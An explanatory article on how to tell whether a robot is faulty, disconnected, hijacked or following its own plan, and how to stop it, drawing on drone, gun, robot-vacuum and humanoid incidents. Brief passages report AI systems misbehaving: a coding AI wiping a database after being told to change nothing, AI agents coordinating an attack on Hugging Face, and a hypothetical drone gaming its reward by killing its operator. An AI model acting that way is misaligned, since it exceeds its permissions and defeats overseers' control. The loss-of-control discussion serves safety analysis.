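# Robots out of human control: recognising them, stopping them and deciding whether to destroy them

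## What "autonomous" and "rogue" mean when said of a robot

A robot is out of control when the people responsible for it can no longer direct or stop it. Operators have lost control of military drones, and in 2026 companies lost control of AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that take a series of actions, using tools, to reach a goal. The causes range from a dead radio to a hostile takeover, and what to do next depends on the cause. For example, a drone that has only lost its signal, unlike a hijacked one, may circle until its crew regains control. Engineers, soldiers, lawyers and philosophers each have terms for these situations, but the terms overlap in confusing ways, and news reports tend to mix terms from all four groups.

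The word "rogue" has been applied to a drone whose operators lost control of it. In September 2009 SatNews, a satellite-industry news site, carried a story headlined "Machine Rebellion Begins" by Lewis Page of the British technology site The Register. Page wrote that an MQ-9 Reaper, a US Air Force drone flying over Afghanistan, had "rebelled against its human controllers" and become a "rogue machine". The Air Force statement he quoted was more restrained. The operators had lost "positive control" of the aircraft, it stayed on a course out of Afghan airspace, and a crewed jet brought it down. StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2009) attributed the loss of control to a failed communications link, but the Air Force had not settled on a cause, and its spokesman told Air & Space Magazine that an investigation might take months.

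Page was joking. Gizmodo quoted his list of possible motives for the drone, which runs through treachery, escape and boredom before it arrives at "a mundane, non-anthropomorphic technical fault of some kind". Others used the same words with less of a wink. The Escapist's *The Real Robot Uprising Begins, Then Ends* described the aircraft as both a "rogue robot" and "autonomously controlled", although a Reaper has a pilot, who sits on the ground. A year earlier The Register (2008) had written of "rebellious machine warriors" because the gun on a tracked army robot had moved when nobody meant it to. (Later reporting corrected the facts of that story, so it is good only as a specimen of vocabulary.)

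"Autonomous", "rogue" and "rebelled" are different claims, and each needs different evidence. The Air Force statement supports none of them.

### Automated, autonomous, volitional

An automated machine runs through a fixed sequence. For example, a factory arm welds the same seam all day, and if someone moves the car door ten centimetres, the arm makes the same movements and misses the seam.

In the engineer's sense, a robot has some autonomy once it can adjust its actions to what it senses. ISO 8373, the international standard for robotics vocabulary, defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on the robot's current state and sensing, without human intervention. Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees, and even a robot vacuum cleaner has some. The intentions are those of the people who built or deployed the robot, so an engineer who calls a robot highly autonomous means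 that it is good at doing what those people want without their intervention.

The US Department of Defense has a narrower test for weapons in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. A weapon counts as autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets" without further human input. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes this test as functional rather than physical. The test depends on who picks the target. An aircraft that takes off, navigates and lands without human help is not an autonomous weapon if a person chooses what it shoots at. The Reaper of 2009 was not an autonomous weapon by this test.

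This is a US definition, and it may change soon. International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress. Just Security, a law and policy site, complained in July 2026 that people routinely conflate "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" systems. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, but officials were still revising it in late September, as Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome* reported from the Washington Post. The January 2023 text is therefore the one to use. CSIS wants the new version to cover the software that assigns targets to many drones as well as the drones themselves. That seems right by the directive's own logic, because if the test is who selects the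 target, it should not matter whether the selection happens on the drone.

Volition means acting on aims that are the agent's own, which is a much stronger claim than either kind of autonomy. The best-known philosophical account is Harry Frankfurt's, in his 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Frankfurt starts from an addict who takes a drug while wishing he did not want it. For Frankfurt, a person is someone who wants some of their desires, and not others, to lead to action. He used the word "wanton" for a creature that acts on its strongest desire without caring which desire that is, and he put animals and small children in that class. Other philosophers require less for volition, but any serious account requires more than choosing a path from sensor data.

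Now take a delivery robot, the knee-high wheeled kind that carries groceries along pavements. Its route goes straight on, and it turns left.

The turn may be autonomy as ISO 8373 defines it, if the robot sensed a blocked pavement and planned a way round that will make it four minutes late. If it is heading for the river, it is no longer performing its intended task. That is a failure of the autonomy it was meant to have, and nothing in the standard supports calling it more autonomous.

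The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) does not apply to an unarmed robot that takes a wrong turn, because it excludes unarmed platforms, autonomous or not. If the robot were armed, the test would concern how it picks targets, and a wrong turn would not show how it does so.

On Frankfurt's account, an observer would need two kinds of evidence to call a robot autonomous: that it has wants, and that it wants to act on some of them rather than others. Seeing the robot turn left, even a hundred times, is not evidence of either.

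### Positive control and lost link

An operator has positive control of a machine when they can communicate with it and their commands take effect. They can lose control because the radio or network connection fails, which is called a lost link, or because the machine receives commands but can't respond, for example when its steering has jammed.

Lost links are routine, and designers plan for them. When the satellite link to a Predator or Reaper drops, the aircraft generally circles where it is and waits for commands (The Register, 2010). Strictly speaking, the circling drone is out of control because nobody can command it, but it is still doing what its owners programmed it to do. Cheaper machines are less able to cope with a lost link. According to CSIS, most of today's battlefield drones, ground robots and boats fall out of the sky or drift off course when jamming or terrain cuts the link.

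This is why autonomy and control are separate questions. The directive has a category for "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, such as defences that shoot down incoming fire faster than a person could approve each shot. These weapons select their own targets, so they are autonomous in the full sense, but a human watches them and can step in. The directive also requires clear procedures for operators to deactivate system functions, and the ability to shut down deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. By contrast, a radio-controlled toy car with a stuck throttle is out of control even though it has no autonomy.

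More autonomy makes a loss of control more serious, because the machine can keep acting instead of crashing. Supervision can also weaken until little of it is left. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, revised US targeting doctrine from April 2026 envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In current practice, a human initiates them. Monitoring is positive control only if the person watching can stop the action in time.

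### When "rogue" is the right word

In the strict sense, a robot is rogue when it chooses and pursues a course that the humans responsible for it did not authorise. Deviations caused by a fault, a lost link or a hijacker do not count. Choosing here requires only autonomy in the engineering sense, meaning that the robot planned the course itself. It does not require an inner life or the desires about desires that Frankfurt describes.

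From the pavement, the different reasons for that left turn look the same:

| Why the delivery robot turned left | Does the operator have positive control? | Right word |
|---|---|---|
| It sensed roadworks and planned a detour | Yes | Autonomous, working normally |
| Its mobile connection dropped and it kept driving | No | Lost link |
| Its steering jammed while the connection held | No: commands arrive and do nothing | Fault |
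| A stranger is sending it commands | No | Hijacking |
| It planned a course nobody authorised, with link and hardware sound | Perhaps: the stop command may still work | Rogue |

A rogue robot can still be under human control. If a robot heads for the river on a plan of its own and halts a minute later when the operator presses stop, it was rogue for that minute, but the operator was able to stop it throughout.

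The table's distinction between a fault and a rogue is shaky. Suppose the robot's makers trained it to deliver fast, and it has learned to cut through private gardens. Nothing is broken, but the maker's lawyers would surely call this a defect. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish misalignment, where the system pursues the wrong goals, from "pure malfunctions", where something simply goes wrong. They call both malfunctions, and expect pure malfunctions to continue even if someone solves misalignment.

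*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the line is ever sharp. The paper divides control into four aspects, including alignment (whether the goals match) and variety (whether a system has enough capacity to handle the conditions it meets). One of its examples is a launch on a cold morning with an O-ring that could not take the temperature. People who think launching was the right goal will see a lack of variety in the O-ring, while those who think it was the wrong goal for that morning will see a failure of alignment. Similarly, the garden-crossing robot can be described as having the wrong goal, or as having the right goal but being unable to recognise a garden. Both descriptions can be true, and they suggest different repairs.

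So a robot should be called "rogue" only after the other explanations have failed. Military practice already tends to follow this order. The 2012 version of the directive listed causes of weapon failure, and the part quoted by the Federation of American Scientists includes jamming, spoofing, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The list does not include a weapon having aims of its own. Leaving this out was reasonable in 2012 and still is for most robots, but it is less safe for a robot that runs on a general-purpose AI model and makes its own plans.

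### What a mutiny would take

The Register also called the 2009 Reaper "mutinous", the most demanding of these terms. In US military law, the core case of mutiny is a soldier who, acting with at least one other person and intending to override lawful authority, refuses to obey orders or do his duty. Violence or disturbance with the same intent also counts. A soldier who refuses alone, without violence or disturbance, is guilty of disobedience instead.

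A robot has no duties, so it commits no offence when it departs from its specification. Under the directive, the duties fall on the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon.

Refusal is partly observable. An investigator with good logs can establish that a valid order reached the robot, that the robot was able to carry it out, and that it did something else. Refusal requires all three, so a drone with a dead receiver cannot refuse an order, because none has reached it. The investigator cannot directly observe in the logs whether the robot intended to override authority, and without evidence of that intent can report only non-compliance.

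A mutiny requires machines to act together, so the lone aircraft over Afghanistan could not have mutinied. Acting together is also the part most likely to fool people. If forty delivery robots turn left at the same moment, it looks like a conspiracy, but robots with the same faulty update would do that without communicating, and so would hijacked robots. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) worry particularly about hijacking, in which a human or AI attacker finds a vulnerability common to many robots and sends malicious instructions to all of them. To show that robots acted together, an investigator needs evidence that they communicated and that the communication changed what they did. Such evidence is obtainable in principle, and the AI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 did leave a record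 of messages to one another, according to the AI evaluation organisation METR.

### How serious is one stray robot?

"Loss of control" has no fixed meaning either. Stix and colleagues found that in the car industry it can mean a skid, and in aviation it can mean that an aircraft has left its flight path or that a remote pilot can't command it. For AI, they compare two definitions negotiated by large groups of experts. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues apply both definitions to a coding AI that wiped a company's database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The case meets only the first definition, because people easily regained control. The same is true of a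 delivery robot that ignores its recall but is then picked up and carried by someone.

Their own answer is a scale with three degrees:

- *Deviation*: some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain.
- *Bounded loss of control*: great damage, difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but possible.
- *Strict loss of control*: maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction.

The scale has two axes, severity (how many people the event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Stix and colleagues use economic cost as a stand-in for both. The line between Deviation and the bounded kind sits at about $1.4 billion, which is a $1 billion threshold from a US government risk assessment of 2011, adjusted for inflation. To plot events that differ so much in size they use a logarithmic score:

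score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The top of the scale is $550 trillion, its figure for extinction. The $1.4 billion line scores 62. A delivery robot that wrecks itself and a parked car, at a guessed cost of $20,000, scores about 29. That is nearly half of 62, although $1.4 billion is 70,000 times as much as $20,000.

One stray robot is therefore well within the Deviation category, and it falls below every scenario that Stix and colleagues plotted. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and judged 12 concrete enough to put a cost on, the lowest being $30 billion. The literature on losing control of AI is about much larger events than a single wheeled robot could cause.

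The scale is weakest at describing stray robots, because Stix and colleagues use the same cost figure for severity and persistence, though they acknowledge that the two are not always equivalent. Every event therefore scores the same on both axes, and a cheap robot that nobody can stop has no distinct place on the scale. For someone facing the machine, how bad it is and whether they can stop it are separate questions, and the second is often more urgent.

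A single robot could still rank higher on the scale depending on what it hits. It could also rank higher by acting with other machines. In the worst cases that Vermeer and colleagues describe, robots, vehicles and drones carry explosives to the fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which handle a third of US container shipping. That scenario is hypothetical and would require a great many machines under common control.

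## Finding out why a robot no longer obeys

A robot that ignores its operator may have a fault, may never have received the right command, may have been hijacked or may be following its own plan. The cause matters because the obvious response to one problem can make another worse. For example, restarting a robot often clears a fault, but if a hijacker has access to the robot, they can take control again after the restart.

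### A fault

A broken robot tends not to respond to its surroundings. It repeats a movement, or drives into a wall and keeps pushing. The fault often appears soon after a repair, a collision or a software update. To confirm it, a technician compares the commands that reached the motors with what the motors did. If the command was to hold still but the arm swung, the technician can open the machine and look for what failed between the command and the movement.

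A malfunctioning robot can look enraged. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025), an entry in the intergovernmental body's database of AI incidents, describes a Unitree H1 humanoid that thrashed about while hanging from a crane in a laboratory in 2025, brought the crane down and narrowly missed the technicians. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) records other humanoids thrashing and crashing in Beijing in August 2026. A person who moved like that would be furious or terrified, and it is hard to watch the robot without thinking that it is too.

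The deadliest case of this confusion happened on 12 October 2007 at Lohatla, a South African army training ground. A twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun swung away from its target area and fired, killing nine soldiers. The next day Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, described a "wildly swinging computerised" gun that emptied both its 250-round magazines while an officer risked her life trying to stop it. Within a week The Register, in *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007), asked whether a software glitch was to blame for the "berserker".

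Jim O'Halloran, an air-defence specialist at the publisher Jane's, suspected that a shell had jammed and gone off in the breech. He called the event a tragic accident but "not a robot gone out of control", according to Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007). Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, had already given parliament his account. He said that eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, and that one fired for an eighth of a second immediately after technicians had finished repairing it. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, gives the minister's figures as eight shells in two seconds. The two versions of his account disagree, but both imply far fewer than 500 rounds.

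In January 2008 a military board of inquiry and the police concluded that the cause was mechanical, and ruled out software and human negligence. On Gun 124, the connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Kirsten (2008) records in *Accident investigation* that the board had set up a technical committee to investigate the failure. Engelbrecht reports that the committee found a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country. Lekota said the manufacturer had never told South Africa about it.

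That earlier failure made the diagnosis especially important. If the army had accepted the software theory, it could have updated the software on every gun and left the same weak part in all of them. In December, before the findings came out, the soldiers' union asked the army to take all similar guns out of service until independent experts had checked them, Sowetan (2007) reported. This makes sense for any unexplained fault, because machines of the same type share their parts.

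There is still a dispute about negligence. Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, told Engelbrecht that the gun's end-stops, which keep a gun from turning outside a set arc, seemed to be missing. He said they would also have cut the gun's electrical and hydraulic systems. Young and the board could both be right, because the broken part would explain why the gun turned and missing end-stops would explain why nothing halted it.

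### A lost link or an operator's mistake

A robot that has only lost its link to the operator still works properly. The operator can recognise a lost link by orderly behaviour that starts when the status messages stop, as the robot follows the routine its designers wrote for that situation and parks, circles or goes home. If other machines on the same network stop sending messages at the same time, the network has probably failed. The operator can confirm the lost link by trying a second channel, if there is one, and by checking afterwards that the robot's behaviour changed at the time of the last message.

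An operator's mistake looks different because the connection works and the robot is doing what it was told or set to do. The operator may have sent the wrong command, picked the wrong machine from a list, or left this one in a mode that ignores remote instructions. The record of commands will contain the error, so a mistake is easy to check for, but the operator has to consider that they might have made one.

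Operators usually respond to a lost link by waiting, which is dangerous if the diagnosis is wrong. A hijacker who has locked the operator out can cause the same loss of contact, and controls the robot for as long as the operator waits. Waiting is also wrong if the robot is not running its lost-link routine. In 2009, a Reaper drone flew on instead of circling, which a failed link alone doesn't explain. Two things can go wrong at once, so a crew that settles on "lost link" may stop looking too early.

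### A hijacking

A hijacked robot behaves in ways that serve the hijacker's aims. It may react to the people in the room, because the hijacker is watching them through its camera.

In May 2024 strangers took over robot vacuum cleaners in several American homes. Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard his make a noise he compared to a broken-up radio signal, with snatches of a voice. He opened the app and saw that someone outside his household was using the live camera and the remote control, according to Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* (2024). He thought it was a glitch and rebooted the machine. Digital Trends' *Hackers take control of robovacs and use them to yell slurs* reports that the voice then came back, sounding like a teenager. Five days later another vacuum of the same brand, in El Paso, shouted racial slurs until its owners unplugged it.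 Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* reports that it is unclear how many machines the hackers reached.

Swenson's first guess, that the vacuum cleaner was faulty, was reasonable because a strange noise nearly always means a fault. But the app then showed him a connection that no authorised user had opened, which confirms a hijacking. Rebooting was then the wrong response, since it clears a temporary error but leaves the stranger's access in place. Cutting the power or the network connection would have worked.

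An operator can also make the opposite mistake and suspect a hijacker when there is none. If they then cut a large robot's network connection, they may lose their only way of sending it a stop command. This hardly matters with a robot vacuum cleaner, because anyone can pick it up.

Deccan Herald's *Robot vacuums hacked across US cities* said one vacuum chased a dog through a Los Angeles home "after going rogue", although a person was steering it.

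### The machine's own plan

A robot following a plan of its own should act purposefully over several steps and adapt when something blocks it, while its hardware and link work properly. A robot controlled by a human hijacker behaves the same way, so investigators need a record that the robot's own software produced the plan before the robot acted, and that no person asked for it. This is easier to check when AI systems write out their reasoning or exchange messages, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, though such text may not fully explain why the system acted.

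The small robot Erbai shows how convincing the signs can be without this record. Surveillance footage from August 2024 shows it rolling into a Shanghai showroom at night and asking some larger robots whether they are working overtime. When one says it has no home, Erbai invites it to come home with it, and twelve robots follow. Feng, in *Video of a robot leading a mass escape stokes laughs and fears*, names the maker as Hangzhou Erbai Intelligent Technology and says the reality was less frightening than the video.

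Erbai's maker said it had staged the scene as a test by ordering Erbai to persuade the other robots, and that the conversation took place in real time. According to Deccan Herald, the Shanghai company that owned the larger robots confirmed the "kidnapping" and said that Erbai had gained access to their internal operating protocol. In King of Computer Media's *China's AI robot "Er Bai" actually led a great escape* (2024), Erbai's creator says she had arranged the experiment with the Shanghai company, which would make the access authorised. The sources also disagree about whether the robots got out. Deccan Herald reports that Erbai led them out of the showroom, while King of Computer Media says the main door was not on the network, so Erbai couldn't open it.

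The video is about equally consistent with a mutiny, a hijacking and a publicity stunt. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, made a similar point about other viral robot clips. One of them featured Mobile ALOHA, a Stanford system. The video's description calls it a "teleoperation system", meaning that a person can steer it, but viewers who watch only the robot can miss this.

Sometimes the reported robot does not exist. In 2023 a US Air Force colonel described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone killed its own operator. He said the drone scored points for destroying missile sites and the operator kept interfering. According to *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023), Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek denied on 2 June that the service had run any such simulation and called the story "a hypothetical thought experiment".

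The thought experiment illustrates a real problem with badly chosen rewards, because a system that scores points only for hits can score more by getting round anyone who forbids them. But the events never happened, so there is no drone to inspect and there are no logs to read, and the story should be left out of any count of how often machines turn on people. The first step in investigating a reported robot rebellion is to find out whether it happened.

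Of the possible responses, treating a robot as an opponent and destroying it does the most harm if the diagnosis is wrong. If the robot had a fault, destroying it may also destroy the evidence, and other robots of the same type will still have the fault. If someone hijacked it, they can take over another one. Failing to recognise a real opponent can also do harm. If the robot's training led it to plan to disobey, restarting it loads the same software with the same goals, and it may well make the same plan again.

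### Why people see intention too soon

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of triangles and a circle moving about. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of this research, explains that most viewers saw living beings, and saw a fight when one triangle vibrated close to another. Triangles have no aims, so the viewers must have supplied the intentions. In later studies, people told elaborate stories about clips of 13 to 23 seconds. People even ascribe intent to automatic doors, according to *Selfhood-attribution in a social context*.

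In his account of why people do this, the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies, or "stances", for predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, an observer predicts the delivery robot's left turn from its mass, speed and battery charge. In the design stance, they rely on what its makers built it to do, which is to steer round obstacles. In the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent that turns left because it *wants* to reach the customer and *believes* the pavement is blocked. The intentional stance requires the least knowledge of robots, and its predictions are often right.

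People disagree about whether predicting a robot's behaviour by attributing beliefs and intentions to it shows that it has them. Dennett thought that if this approach, the intentional stance, reliably predicts what a system does, there is no further fact about whether the system has beliefs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more cautious, arguing that observers' own dispositions can create the impression that a system has intentions, so the claim that it does needs independent support. On either view, a first impression of a robot in the street is weak evidence, because even Dennett's view requires predictions that keep coming true.

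Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, measured how often people take this stance. Their test, InStance, used 34 stories about the humanoid robot iCub, each told in three photographs. Below each story was a slider between a mechanical explanation of what iCub was doing, such as calibration, and a mental one, such as curiosity. On a scale from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental), 106 Italian speakers scored 40.73 on average.

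So people leaned slightly towards the mechanical explanation, which is less gullible than the triangles might suggest. Marchesi and colleagues emphasise that the average was significantly above 0, but that is easy to achieve, because the slider started at 50 and anyone who left it near the middle would score well above 0. The variation is more interesting. One story averaged 10.07 and another 78.16, although the robot and its facial expression were the same. Of the 89 participants who knew nothing about robots, 27 (30.3%) had an average above 50. Two guards watching the same machine could easily disagree about whether it meant to do something. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska later developed and validated a new version of the test to measure such differences between people, in *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (2021).

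The participants in 2019 looked at a robot that grasped, pointed and gazed, whereas *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* (Maier, Leonhardt and colleagues, 2025) paired photographs of real robots with invented stories. Some stories were pleasant, some neutral and some sinister, such as one about a robot that reports children to the secret police. In the second of two experiments, 30 people rated each robot's behaviour from −50 for mechanical to 50 for intentional. The average was −7.05, again on the mechanical side, but robots with sinister stories scored 9.67 points higher than robots with neutral ones. Pleasant stories made no significant difference. People also saw more negative expressions on the faces of robots with sinister stories, though in the first experiment they had rated the faces as neutral beforehand.

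If accidents have the same effect, people will be most inclined to see intention just after a robot has hurt someone. Maier and colleagues tested sinister robots doing bad jobs, not accidents like one caused by a gun's broken gearbox. But their result fits an older finding they cite, that people judge human actions with bad outcomes to be more intentional than those with good ones.

*Helping or watching it happen*, a 2026 study in which people played a board game against a robot called Epi, gives some direct evidence of people reading a fault as a decision. In one game Epi failed to pick up its ball and reached towards a square with an empty hand. The woman playing against it waited, then placed her own ball where it would have blocked Epi from winning if Epi's move had worked. This is one player in one game, and she may have been playing safe.

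*When less is more* (2026) reports that people credited a robot with more of a self when it consistently showed one behavioural cue than when it showed several. The cues were not malfunctions, but repeating one odd action is typical of a fault, and may be what makes a robot look wilful to the person diagnosing it.

An observer can still use the intentional stance to make a testable prediction. If a robot is heading for the river, an observer can block its way. A robot with jammed steering will push against the barrier, while one trying to reach the river should go round it. Going round would count against a simple fault, but it would not show whose plan the robot was following, and ordinary navigation software also steers robots round obstacles.

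### How much an apparent evasion proves

Suppose a robot seems to dodge when its operator presses stop. This naturally suggests that the robot is trying to avoid being stopped. The numbers below are invented to show how to work out how likely that explanation is.

Out of 1,000 alarms about disobedient robots, 900 are caused by faults, 95 by lost links or operator errors, 4 by hijackings and 1 by a robot following its own plan. A faulty robot can appear to evade people. For example, if the stop command locks only one wheel, the robot swerves away from the person approaching it. Suppose robots appear to evade in 1% of cases involving faults, lost links or operator errors, and that hijacked robots and robots following their own plan evade half the time.

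| Explanation | Alarms | Chance of apparent evasion | Evasions expected | Probability after an evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 900 | 1% | 9 | 72% |
| Lost link or operator error | 95 | 1% | 0.95 | 8% |
| Hijacking | 4 | 50% | 2 | 16% |
| The machine's own plan | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 4% |
| All alarms | 1,000 | | 12.45 | 100% |

The last column comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Each explanation's expected evasions are divided by the total:

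P(own plan | evasion) = 0.5 / 12.45 ≈ 0.04

The evasion raises fortyfold, from 0.1% to 4%, the probability that the robot is following its own plan. But faults are so much more common to begin with that even the few that look like evasion outnumber all the other cases. The operator should still take the 4% seriously, and the 16% probability of a hijacking even more so, because together they make a one in five chance that a hijacker or the robot itself is steering it on purpose.

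The result depends heavily on how often observers mistake a fault for evasion, so a report of evasion is weaker evidence when it comes from people who readily see intention. If nervous observers see evasion in 5% of faults and lost links, the probability that the machine is following its own plan drops to about 1%. If careful observers see it in only 0.1%, the probability rises to 14%.

Further evasion also would not show whether the robot has been hijacked or is following its own plan. Hijacked robots and robots with their own plan evade equally often in this example, so hijacking stays four times as likely however many times the robot evades. On this evidence alone, the probability that the robot is following its own plan can never exceed 20%. A robot with a locked wheel will also swerve every time, so ten swerves may be no more informative than one.

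Investigators could also try to rule out the other explanations. Suppose the operator runs three checks, one for faults, one for lost links and operator errors, and one for hijackers. Each detects nine out of ten of the relevant cases and never raises a false alarm. If all three find nothing, the probability that the machine is following its own plan rises to about 29%. A fault that the technicians missed is still more likely, at 53%. To become much more certain that the machine has a plan, the investigators would need to find it.

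The estimate that one alarm in 1,000 comes from such a plan is the figure most likely to be wrong in future. It may be too high for a vacuum cleaner and too low for robots that run on general-purpose AI models. If 10 alarms in 1,000 came from such plans and 891 from faults, one apparent evasion would put the probability of a plan at about 30%, before anyone had investigated.

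## Stopping a robot without destroying it

An operator can often stop a robot before anyone knows why it disobeyed. This gives people time to diagnose the problem and, unlike destruction, is usually reversible. But most ways of stopping a robot rely on some part of it still working, and that may be the part that has failed. So operators start with an ordinary command and move on to methods that depend on less and less of the machine.

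### From a halt command to a pulled battery

If the delivery robot is heading for the river, its operator first sends a normal halt command from the console that sends its routes. This is the best way to stop it if it works, because the robot brakes smoothly, keeps its records and stays in contact. But the command won't arrive if the network link is down, and a hijacker may have changed the robot's software to ignore it.

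An emergency stop is a separate control that overrides the others. On a factory machine it is typically a red button, on a yellow background where practical, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*. Designers usually wire it to act on the motors directly, bypassing the software that plans the robot's movements, so it still works when that software plans a dangerous movement.

The button's effect on the motors varies. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Schneider Electric's *difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1 and Stop Category 2* explains the technical differences, and wenglor's *Stop Category* also covers which categories a machine may use in an emergency.

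| Stop category | Power to the motors | Allowed in an emergency? | What the delivery robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off immediately | Yes | Rolls on until friction or a mechanical brake stops it |
| 1 | Stays on during braking, then goes off | Yes | Brakes to a halt, then its motors go dead |
| 2 | Stays on throughout | No | Halts at the kerb with live motors, ready to go on |

Although little can go wrong with a Category 0 stop, a machine can keep moving after it loses power. A heavy saw blade may spin for a long time unless its motor brakes it. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people not to enter a machine's working area while the machine coasts down. Category 1 can stop the blade sooner if the brakes and their controller work.

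ISO 13850, the standard for designing emergency stops, covers nearly all machines. It exempts hand-held and hand-operated machines, and any machine on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Even where a stop is compulsory, engineers treat it as a backup. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* calls it a "complementary protective measure", which means that fences, guards and safe design should come first. That order makes sense in a factory, but a robot that carries soup between restaurant tables has no fence around it, so much of the protection has to come from the emergency stop.

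If the emergency stop fails, the next step is to cut the power by hand. This is easy with a machine on a cable, but a delivery robot carries its own battery, probably under a locked cover to deter thieves, so whoever catches up with it needs the key. Pulling the battery can also wipe any records in temporary memory, which may be the evidence needed to tell a fault from a hijacking. Losing those records is acceptable when the robot is two metres from the river.

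After that, people can block the robot, lift it or hold it down. One person can lift a robot vacuum cleaner, but holding a human-sized robot means standing within reach of its motors, contrary to the warning about coasting machines.

### A stop that works when the signal fails

An operator across the street cannot reach a button on the robot and needs a wireless stop. If the remote control has to send a message to stop the robot, that message may not get through. Designers can avoid this problem by having the remote send a regular signal, often called a heartbeat, for as long as the robot is allowed to move. The robot stops when it has received no heartbeat for a set time, so it also stops if the remote's battery runs out.

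The robot keeps moving while it waits for the missing signal, and again while it brakes. For a robot travelling at speed *v*, with a timeout *t* and braking at a rate *a*, the distance is:

distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

At 1.5 m/s, a brisk walk, with a timeout of 0.5 seconds and braking at 1.5 m/s²:

distance = 1.5 × 0.5 + 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.75 m + 0.75 m = 1.5 m

So a robot that loses its signal one metre from the water will end up in it. At 3 m/s the same robot needs 4.5 metres to stop, three times as far, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Halving the timeout at the original speed saves only about 40 centimetres and makes false alarms more likely, since wireless connections often drop out for a fraction of a second. An operator whose robot freezes in the road several times a day will be tempted to lengthen the timeout or switch the function off.

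A heartbeat also does nothing against a hijacker who can imitate it.

### Why cutting the power makes a humanoid fall

A robot on four wheels stays upright with its motors off, but a robot on two legs stands on a patch of floor not much bigger than its feet, and stays up only because its motors keep making small corrections at the ankles, knees and hips. Without power, its joints go slack and it collapses. If a robot 1.3 metres tall toppled with its joints rigid, its head would hit the floor at about 6 m/s. A limp robot crumples instead, but it is still heavy, and nobody beside it can be sure which way it will fall.

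A category 1 stop can keep a humanoid from falling. The robot kneels or sits down under its own power, and the motors switch off once it is stable. This requires working sensors, motors and balance software, and a fault in one of them may be the reason someone pressed the button. Designers therefore have to choose between a stop that makes the robot fall and a stop that may not work. They could fit both, but then somebody has to decide in a second or two which one to use.

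The choice gets much easier once the robot is on the ground, as one was in Beijing in August 2026.

### Two humanoids that staff struggled to switch off

The robot was giving a demonstration at the World Robot Conference. According to NDTV (2026), its remote-control connection apparently failed, and it then fell onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs. Several engineers tried to hold it down but seemed unable to switch it off straight away. RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026) credits footage of the incident to the Chinese portal Cnwest.

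Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) attributes the behaviour to a technical malfunction rather than to the robot acting independently. This is by far the most likely explanation, since the movements achieved nothing. However, neither NDTV nor Pulse Nigeria quotes the maker or the organisers, and the remote's reported failure is unconfirmed. The balance software may have kept sending corrections that would have made sense for a standing robot, but this is a guess.

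The robot was lying on its back and could not fall any further, so cutting the power at once would have been safe, and it is odd that the engineers had to wrestle with it. Either there was no quick way to cut the power or nobody could reach the switch past the moving limbs. If the only stop was on the remote, the failure that started the trouble also disabled the stop. A heartbeat is meant to cover this case, because the robot stops itself when the regular signal from its controller is lost.

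Another humanoid at the conference ran too fast in a trial and could not stop or turn, according to Adnkronos' *Robot umanoidi fuori controllo in Cina, i video dei malfunzionamenti*. It hit the barrier beside the track and fell backwards, with sparks coming from its waist. The barrier stopped the robot without a signal or a battery, and nobody had to come within its reach.

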